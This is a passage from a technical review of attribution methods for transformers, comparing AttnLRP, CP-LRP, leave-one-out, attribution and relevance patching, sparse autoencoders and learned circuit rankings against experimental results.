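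Binder and colleagues base their central argument on the layers that have not yet been randomized. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part and $g$ is the upper part with random weights. If the output of $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output of the whole network, whatever $g$ does. A faithful heatmap must then give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. In one of their examples, the surface of a lake was irrelevant to the trained network and stayed irrelevant after they randomized the upper layers. Skip connections also limit the effect of randomization, because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should not have changed much either.

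They also proved that random noise gets nearly the best possible score on the usual similarity measure, because two noisy maps have no covariance. Ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change would therefore put noisy methods near the top. They accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the heatmap at all, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a heatmap to change completely. It is less effective against Sixt and colleagues' comparison of the cat and spaniel classes in a fully trained network. Pixels that the lower layers ignore should be irrelevant to both classes, but the remaining pixels should not receive nearly identical scores for the two classes. In that comparison, similarities were close to 1 for methods that converged and 0.4 to 0.8 for those that did not.

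Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long because images in the standard datasets usually contain a single object. A method can then do well in a blurring test by finding that object, even if it would highlight the same object for any class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes both the good results in blurring tests and the insensitivity to random weights to the way these methods filter out negative values.

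All these experiments used convolutional image networks or simpler ones. The main experiments in the AttnLRP paper do not include a randomization test, and Weiqiu You and colleagues, who later criticized the method, did not run one either. The proof about z-plus gives no reason to expect AttnLRP to fail such a test on language models, but it does not show that AttnLRP would pass. A useful test would scramble the upper layers of a language model and compare signed relevance scores, since their absolute values partly reflect the input itself.

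### What the derivation can justify

The Taylor expansions behind AttnLRP's rules come from Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework introduced in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). The paper describes the choice of reference point as the one free variable in a Taylor decomposition, and the scores can change greatly with that choice. For example, suppose the function is $x_1 + x_2$, the inputs are 2 and 3, and each input's score is its slope times its distance from the reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference, the scores are 2 and 3. With (−3, 3), where the function is also zero, they are 5 and 0, and with (2, −2) they are 0 and 5. All three pairs sum to the function's output, 5.

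Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, analysed the framework for ReLU networks. They showed that it yields essentially gradient times input if the reference points stay the same under small changes to the input, but that if the points may vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. Shapley values, by contrast, follow uniquely from a set of axioms. Sixt and Landgraf also found that many reference points in a small network lay outside the region where the linear approximation is valid.

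Their proofs predate AttnLRP and do not cover attention, so they must be applied to it with care. The problem affects AttnLRP's rules for softmax, products and normalization, because those rules depend on the team's own choices, but it does not affect the linear layers, where every reference point gives the epsilon rule.

Achtibat and colleagues defend those choices by citing numerical stability and the perturbation results. These are reasonable grounds for an engineering decision, but the Taylor expansion also permits other rules, including gradient times input, which scored 0.18 on Wikipedia. The case for AttnLRP's scores therefore has to rest mostly on experiments.

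### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out (LOO) is the most direct measure of an input's importance, because it removes that input alone and records how much the output changes. It needs a separate forward pass for every token, so an approximation that requires less computation would be valuable. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by You and colleagues, tests whether AttnLRP is such an approximation.

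They began with a product of three numbers, $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. A network can compute this as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ or as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. AttnLRP splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. Under the first grouping, $x_3$ gets 12 and $x_1 x_2$ gets 12, which is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. Under the second, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

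| How the network computes the product | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The one-step scores follow from the general form of AttnLRP's rule, which gives each of $N$ factors an equal share. The LOO scores add up to 72, three times the output, so no method that conserves relevance could match their size. Such a method could still match their proportions, as the one-step scores do, but the scores from the two groupings do not. The two groupings also violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation.

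The two networks differ internally, which offers a partial defense of AttnLRP. One contains the intermediate value $x_1 x_2$ and the other contains $x_2 x_3$, so a method that scores internal parts should describe them differently. But this does not explain why an input should count for twice as much when its effect on the output is the same.

The softmax between ordinary attention's two multiplications prevents this kind of regrouping, so You et al. trained a small attention network without softmax on handwritten digits and computed the same function in both orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, where identical scores would give 1. Their correlations with LOO were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but its correlation with LOO was −0.37, so invariance alone does not make an attribution accurate.

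The more realistic test used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two sets of film reviews, SST (short sentences) and IMDB (longer texts). The table gives each method's average correlation with LOO and its score on perturbation curves.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, curves | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
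| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP, which ignores queries and keys, agrees with LOO much better than AttnLRP does on SST and about equally well on IMDB. Even a score of 0.52 is only loose agreement. You et al. blame the softmax rule and give two reasons. One is that LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that are all close to zero, but this doesn't fit AttnLRP's rule, which multiplies by the input and so assigns no relevance to an input of zero.

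Their other reason is more convincing. The slope at the current point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. If two matching scores are both 10, each attention weight is 0.5. Lowering one score to zero reduces its weight by almost 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope gives a drop of 2.5, which is impossible because the weight must stay between 0 and 1.

They then switched individual layers from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly higher than switching all twelve. On IMDB, switching only the last two lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20, and switching the first seven to nine gave the best results, around 0.30. The late layers are the main problem on SST, but this is not clearly true on IMDB. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of softmax, because CP-LRP also changes how relevance is divided between attention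 weights and values.

LOO itself looks worse on the curves than either LRP variant. On IMDB this could be partly an artefact, since You and colleagues deleted tokens in blocks of 16 but computed LOO for single tokens. On SST they deleted single tokens, and LOO still scored lower, though only 0.01 below CP-LRP.

Leave-one-out (LOO) scores and perturbation curves measure different things. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough to make the model call it positive. Removing only one changes nothing, so LOO gives both a score of zero. A perturbation curve falls sharply when both words are removed early, so a method does better on this test if it gives both a high score. Low agreement with LOO therefore doesn't prove that AttnLRP is wrong, and a high perturbation score doesn't mean that AttnLRP predicts the effect of removing a single word.

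On IMDB, CP-LRP also beats AttnLRP on the curves, which reverses the result in the AttnLRP paper. One likely reason is that BERT lacks feed-forward blocks that multiply two input-dependent quantities. Such blocks accounted for about half of AttnLRP's advantage on LLaMa 2. You et al. acknowledge that they studied only BERT and toy networks, that masking a token may itself produce an unnatural input, and that they offer no better rule.

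### Relevance for word order

A transformer also needs each token's position, which positional encodings supply. BERT and GPT-2 add a list of numbers representing the position to each token's embedding, while LLaMa rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. A head that always attends to the previous word relies on this information and hardly at all on what the words are, so a heatmap over words alone has no natural way to show that reliance.

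Bakish and colleagues argue in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier LRP work on transformers overlooked the positional part of the input. They designed rules that also carry relevance through the positional encodings, and found that adding this relevance can greatly improve explanations of attention models. If they are right, AttnLRP's token scores leave out positional information the model uses, even where the method's rules for softmax and products work well. Bakish and colleagues did not revise those rules, so their work does not settle the disputes over how attention should divide the rest of the relevance.

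## How relevance compares with patching and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out which internal parts carry out a computation and how. Before accepting a claim about mechanism, they usually expect someone to have changed the part and seen the output change as predicted. They also expect the part to be a meaningful unit rather than an arbitrary slice of the network. A relevance score alone shows neither, because the backward pass that produces it doesn't change the model's computation, and the researcher chooses which units to score.

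Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue the first point in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. They mask each attention head in turn and measure how much the model's loss on reasoning problems rises. They call gradient-based scores "correlational" because removing a part with a large gradient may do no harm, and a part with a small gradient may still be needed.

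That word is a little unfair to LRP, whose scores come from the model's own weights and activations, not from a pattern across examples. LRP's real weakness is that its scores describe the model near its current state, so they may not predict the effect of a change as large as removing a head. Sheth and colleagues compared their method with a pruning method based on weight sizes and activations, not with LRP, so their results don't show whether masking finds better heads than relevance does.

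### Activation patching and its fast estimate

The field's standard intervention is activation patching, which needs two prompts. For example, the first might be "Then, Tom and Mary went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the ball and the answer is "Tom". A researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved value, and measures the change in the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Tom". If this difference drops from 3 to 1, the component's effect is −2. Every component needs its own forward pass, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

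Neel Nanda introduced attribution patching as a fast estimate. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient:

$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Here $n(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$, $L$ is the logit difference, and the gradient comes from the original run. If an activation would go from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every component.

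The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the old value to the new one, and in a deep network it often doesn't. Suppose a normalization layer divides the list (3, 4) by its length, 5, so the first number becomes 0.6. Patching turns the 3 into −3, and the output becomes −0.6, a change of −1.2. But the slope at the starting point is 0.128, and multiplying it by the input's change of −6 predicts an output change of −0.77. Errors like this can build up over many layers, and gradients in large networks are also noisy.

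Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, checked the estimate against real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores agreed weakly (R² = 0.27), but on two of three tasks attribution patching recovered known circuits better than a slower search based on real patching. A rough estimate can apparently separate important connections from unimportant ones even when its individual scores are wrong.

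Attribution patching can also miss parts of a model that matter mainly in combination. When GPT-2 Small has to choose between two names, some heads stop later heads from picking the giver. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that attribution patching gave several of these heads low scores and dropped them from small circuits. They recovered the heads by using attribution patching only for a lenient first pass, then running a slower pruning method on what was left.

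### Two different questions

Relevance and patching would give different results even if both were exact, because relevance divides up the output of one run, while patching measures the effect of swapping in a value from another. For example, a component that promotes people's names in general is equally active in both prompts about Tom and Mary, so patching it changes nothing. It may still receive high relevance for "Mary", since the model would be less likely to produce any name without it.

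Neither answer is wrong. Patching isolates whatever distinguishes the two prompts, so its result depends on the second one. If the second prompt were about the weather, the same component could have a large effect. Relevance needs no second prompt, so it is easier to apply to ordinary text, but it doesn't separate what is specific to this answer from what the model would need for many others.

### Putting LRP inside patching

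Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, joined the two methods, with Nanda as a co-author. The relevance of a component can be written as its activation times a coefficient $\rho$ that the propagation rules determine. Relevance patching (RelP) uses this coefficient in place of the gradient:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\big)^{\top} \rho(n)$$

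A component with an activation of 4 and a coefficient of 0.5 has a relevance of 2. If its activation in the other prompt is also 4, its RelP score is zero, and if that activation is 1, the score is −1.5. Relevance and RelP use the same coefficient, so the same backward pass can be used to compute either.

The normalization example shows why the coefficient can work better than the gradient. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues did, so the slope becomes 1/5 and RelP correctly predicts a change of −1.2. The prediction is exact only because changing 3 to −3 leaves the length of the list at 5.

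To test the method, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another, and ran them through eight models. They computed how closely each estimate correlated with real activation patching. In the table, the first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second for RelP.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
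|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
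| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching is useless, while RelP is nearly as good as activation patching. For attention outputs, RelP's gains are mostly small because attribution patching already does well, and on GPT-2 Small RelP is slightly worse. RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62, so it may not remain accurate on larger models. The test also covers only one kind of sentence, with a one-word answer and a ready-made second prompt.

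This is good evidence for LRP as an estimate of causal effects, but only indirect evidence about AttnLRP. The paper's overview of propagation rules includes CP-LRP's constant attention weights, but according to its appendix, the experiments used no special rule for attention. They used ordinary gradients through the softmax and did not apply AttnLRP's equal split to the products inside attention heads. The improvement must therefore come from the rules for normalization, activation functions and, in the Qwen2 and Gemma models, gated feed-forward blocks.

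### Neurons with several meanings

Finding meaningful units is a separate problem that better propagation rules don't solve. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active for both legal language and cooking, a relevance of 4 doesn't show which of the two the model was using. Relevance Maximization helps somewhat because it picks example images for one particular output, but the neuron still responds to unrelated things.

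A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. Researchers train it to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time:

$$x = b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k + e$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, $f_k(x)$ is how strongly feature $k$ is active, $b$ is a constant, and $e$ is the remaining error. For a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, the dictionary might hold 32,768 features. Researchers hope that topics such as legal language and cooking end up as separate features.

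LRP and SAEs can be used together, because LRP can score the features that SAEs find. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to score SAE features in Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement, the choice between "like" and "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They kept the highest-scoring features and replaced the rest with their average values. About 100 features retained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to retain half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, which took ten steps for each calculation.

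The leftover errors weaken this account slightly. The circuits could include $e$ as a separate component, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance. Part of what the model uses is therefore in these unlabelled errors.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list further problems that recent work has found with SAEs. One concept can split into several features. A general feature can also fail to activate where a narrower one does. For example, a feature for cities might not respond to "Paris" because Paris has its own feature. They also cite 2025 studies in which supervised methods often outperformed SAEs in applications such as steering.

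Their own experiments challenge the premise that neurons make poor units. A feed-forward block mixes its neurons' activations into an output, and they argue that earlier comparisons wrongly treated the entries of that output as the neurons. On four subject-verb agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring the activations themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed the earlier setup, so their figure of 1,500 may be partly due to it.

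Switching from Integrated Gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap with SAE features, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues froze the attention weights in their version of RelP, which makes it close to CP-LRP with an equal split for gated feed-forward blocks. Leaving out the queries and keys did no visible harm when finding feed-forward neurons on these simple tasks.

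They also traced how the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used no second prompt for this question, so the scores were activation times coefficient, which is ordinary relevance. The method returned 257 neurons. The team selected 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering changed the top answer for five of the six groups, the exception being "state".

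When the researchers scaled the activation of one neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in their dataset. This is a much stronger test than the one behind the ice bear neuron, because it follows one neuron over many prompts. It also shows that relevance is well suited to narrowing hundreds of thousands of neurons down to a few worth intervening on. However, choosing 23 neurons for their readable descriptions leaves the other 234 in that circuit unexplained.

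### When single neurons are too small to measure

Written chains of thought are a harder case than short tasks with one-word answers, such as subject-verb agreement and state capitals. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied how well importance can be measured in these chains, using ablation and attribution patching rather than LRP. Mishra tested four small models, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct. The neuron experiments covered only one model family.

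In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 250,880 feed-forward neurons, the median effect of a single neuron on the loss over the reasoning text was 0.000024. Disturbances the size of rounding errors produced effects of about 0.0001, so the typical neuron's effect was too small for the experiment to detect. Mishra then ranked importance separately on two halves of the data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100.

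The effects of single neurons also did not sum to the effect of ablating them together. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects summed to a negative number, which would suggest that the model does slightly better without each neuron. Yet ablating the whole group at once made the model worse in 45 of the 50 cases. The single-neuron figures are rough because they were estimated with attribution patching, which had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation and failed the paper's own validation check. Mishra therefore bases the conclusions on groups.

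This does not contradict the capital-city neuron. We can infer little from a median about the few strongest neurons, and one neuron can determine a single word without measurably affecting pages of arithmetic. But it limits what we can conclude from a ranking of neurons. Anyone who names a neuron as important to a model's reasoning should show that its score recurs on fresh prompts and that ablating it has an effect above the noise. The ice bear example includes neither test for the neuron on its own. This is less of a concern for the Atlas experiments, since attention heads are much larger units and the team ablated them in groups of 20 or more.

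The same study identifies a problem with starting the backward pass from the final answer. A chain of thought usually states the answer before the model gives it formally, so the final answer tokens are almost certain by then and their loss is close to zero. Scores computed from those tokens carry little information about how the model reached the answer. When Mishra pruned attention heads by their importance for the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 27.6 points lower in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 32.2 points lower in the other. The results for the two larger models were too noisy to show which choice was better.

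LRP might be less exposed to this, because it starts from a logit, which stays large when the model is certain. But much of the relevance would probably go to the place where the reasoning already states the answer, which explains how the model copies the answer but not how it does the arithmetic. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by attributing every generated token to all the tokens before it, then passing the influence back along these links until it reaches the prompt. If an answer depends entirely on an intermediate result, and that result depends 70% on one number in the prompt and 30% on another, the two numbers get 0.7 and 0.3 of the credit. The procedure works with any attribution method for single tokens, but it discards negative scores, which AttnLRP is designed to keep.

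### Learning the scores instead

Testing components one at a time is a poor way to choose a set of them if their effects aren't additive. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the components' scores directly. At each step, their method picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, and replaces the others with their values from a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. A few hundred steps produce a single ranking that should work for circuits of any size.

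They compared it with older methods on 12 combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The circuit score in the table measures how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit keeps, averaged over circuit sizes. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit's logit difference in favour of the right answer may be larger than the full model's. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Compactness measures how often the circuit still gives the right answer the higher logit, with more weight on small circuits.

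| Method | Circuit score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| RelP, gradients through attention | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The learned method has a clearly better circuit score, but AttnLRP does well for a method that needs only one backward pass per example and no training. On the benchmark's test set, it beat actual patching of one component at a time. Patching measures the true effect of swapping one component, but a circuit test swaps many at once.

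The table also contains the most direct support so far for AttnLRP's attention rules. Freezing the attention weights lowers scores sharply here, whereas You and colleagues had found that CP-LRP, which freezes them, agreed better with leave-one-out on short film reviews. The tasks may explain the difference. In the task with two names, some heads work by changing where later heads look, and a method that sends no relevance to queries and keys cannot measure that contribution. On GPT-2, RelP scored 0.25 on that task with frozen weights and 1.41 with gradients flowing through attention, while AttnLRP scored 1.40. On Llama 3.1 8B, only AttnLRP did well, scoring 1.88 against 0.41 for RelP with gradients flowing through attention. This suggests that AttnLRP's equal split of products matters too.

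The ranking of these methods isn't fully stable. RelP ranked best among attribution methods on this benchmark in the earlier paper on neuron circuits, which has the same first author.

The learned method's lead over AttnLRP on the circuit score is wider for individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, where the two average about 6.2 and 1.6 over eight tasks. They are nearly equal on compactness, at 0.56 and 0.54, and Integrated Gradients scores higher than both, at 0.60. When Arora and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to SAE features instead, it scored 0.57, so SAEs again showed no advantage over neurons.

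Matryoshka Attribution has an advantage in this comparison because its training objective closely resembles the test. It scores which parts matter for a task across a whole set of prompts and needs a second prompt for each one, while AttnLRP can explain a single answer to a single prompt.
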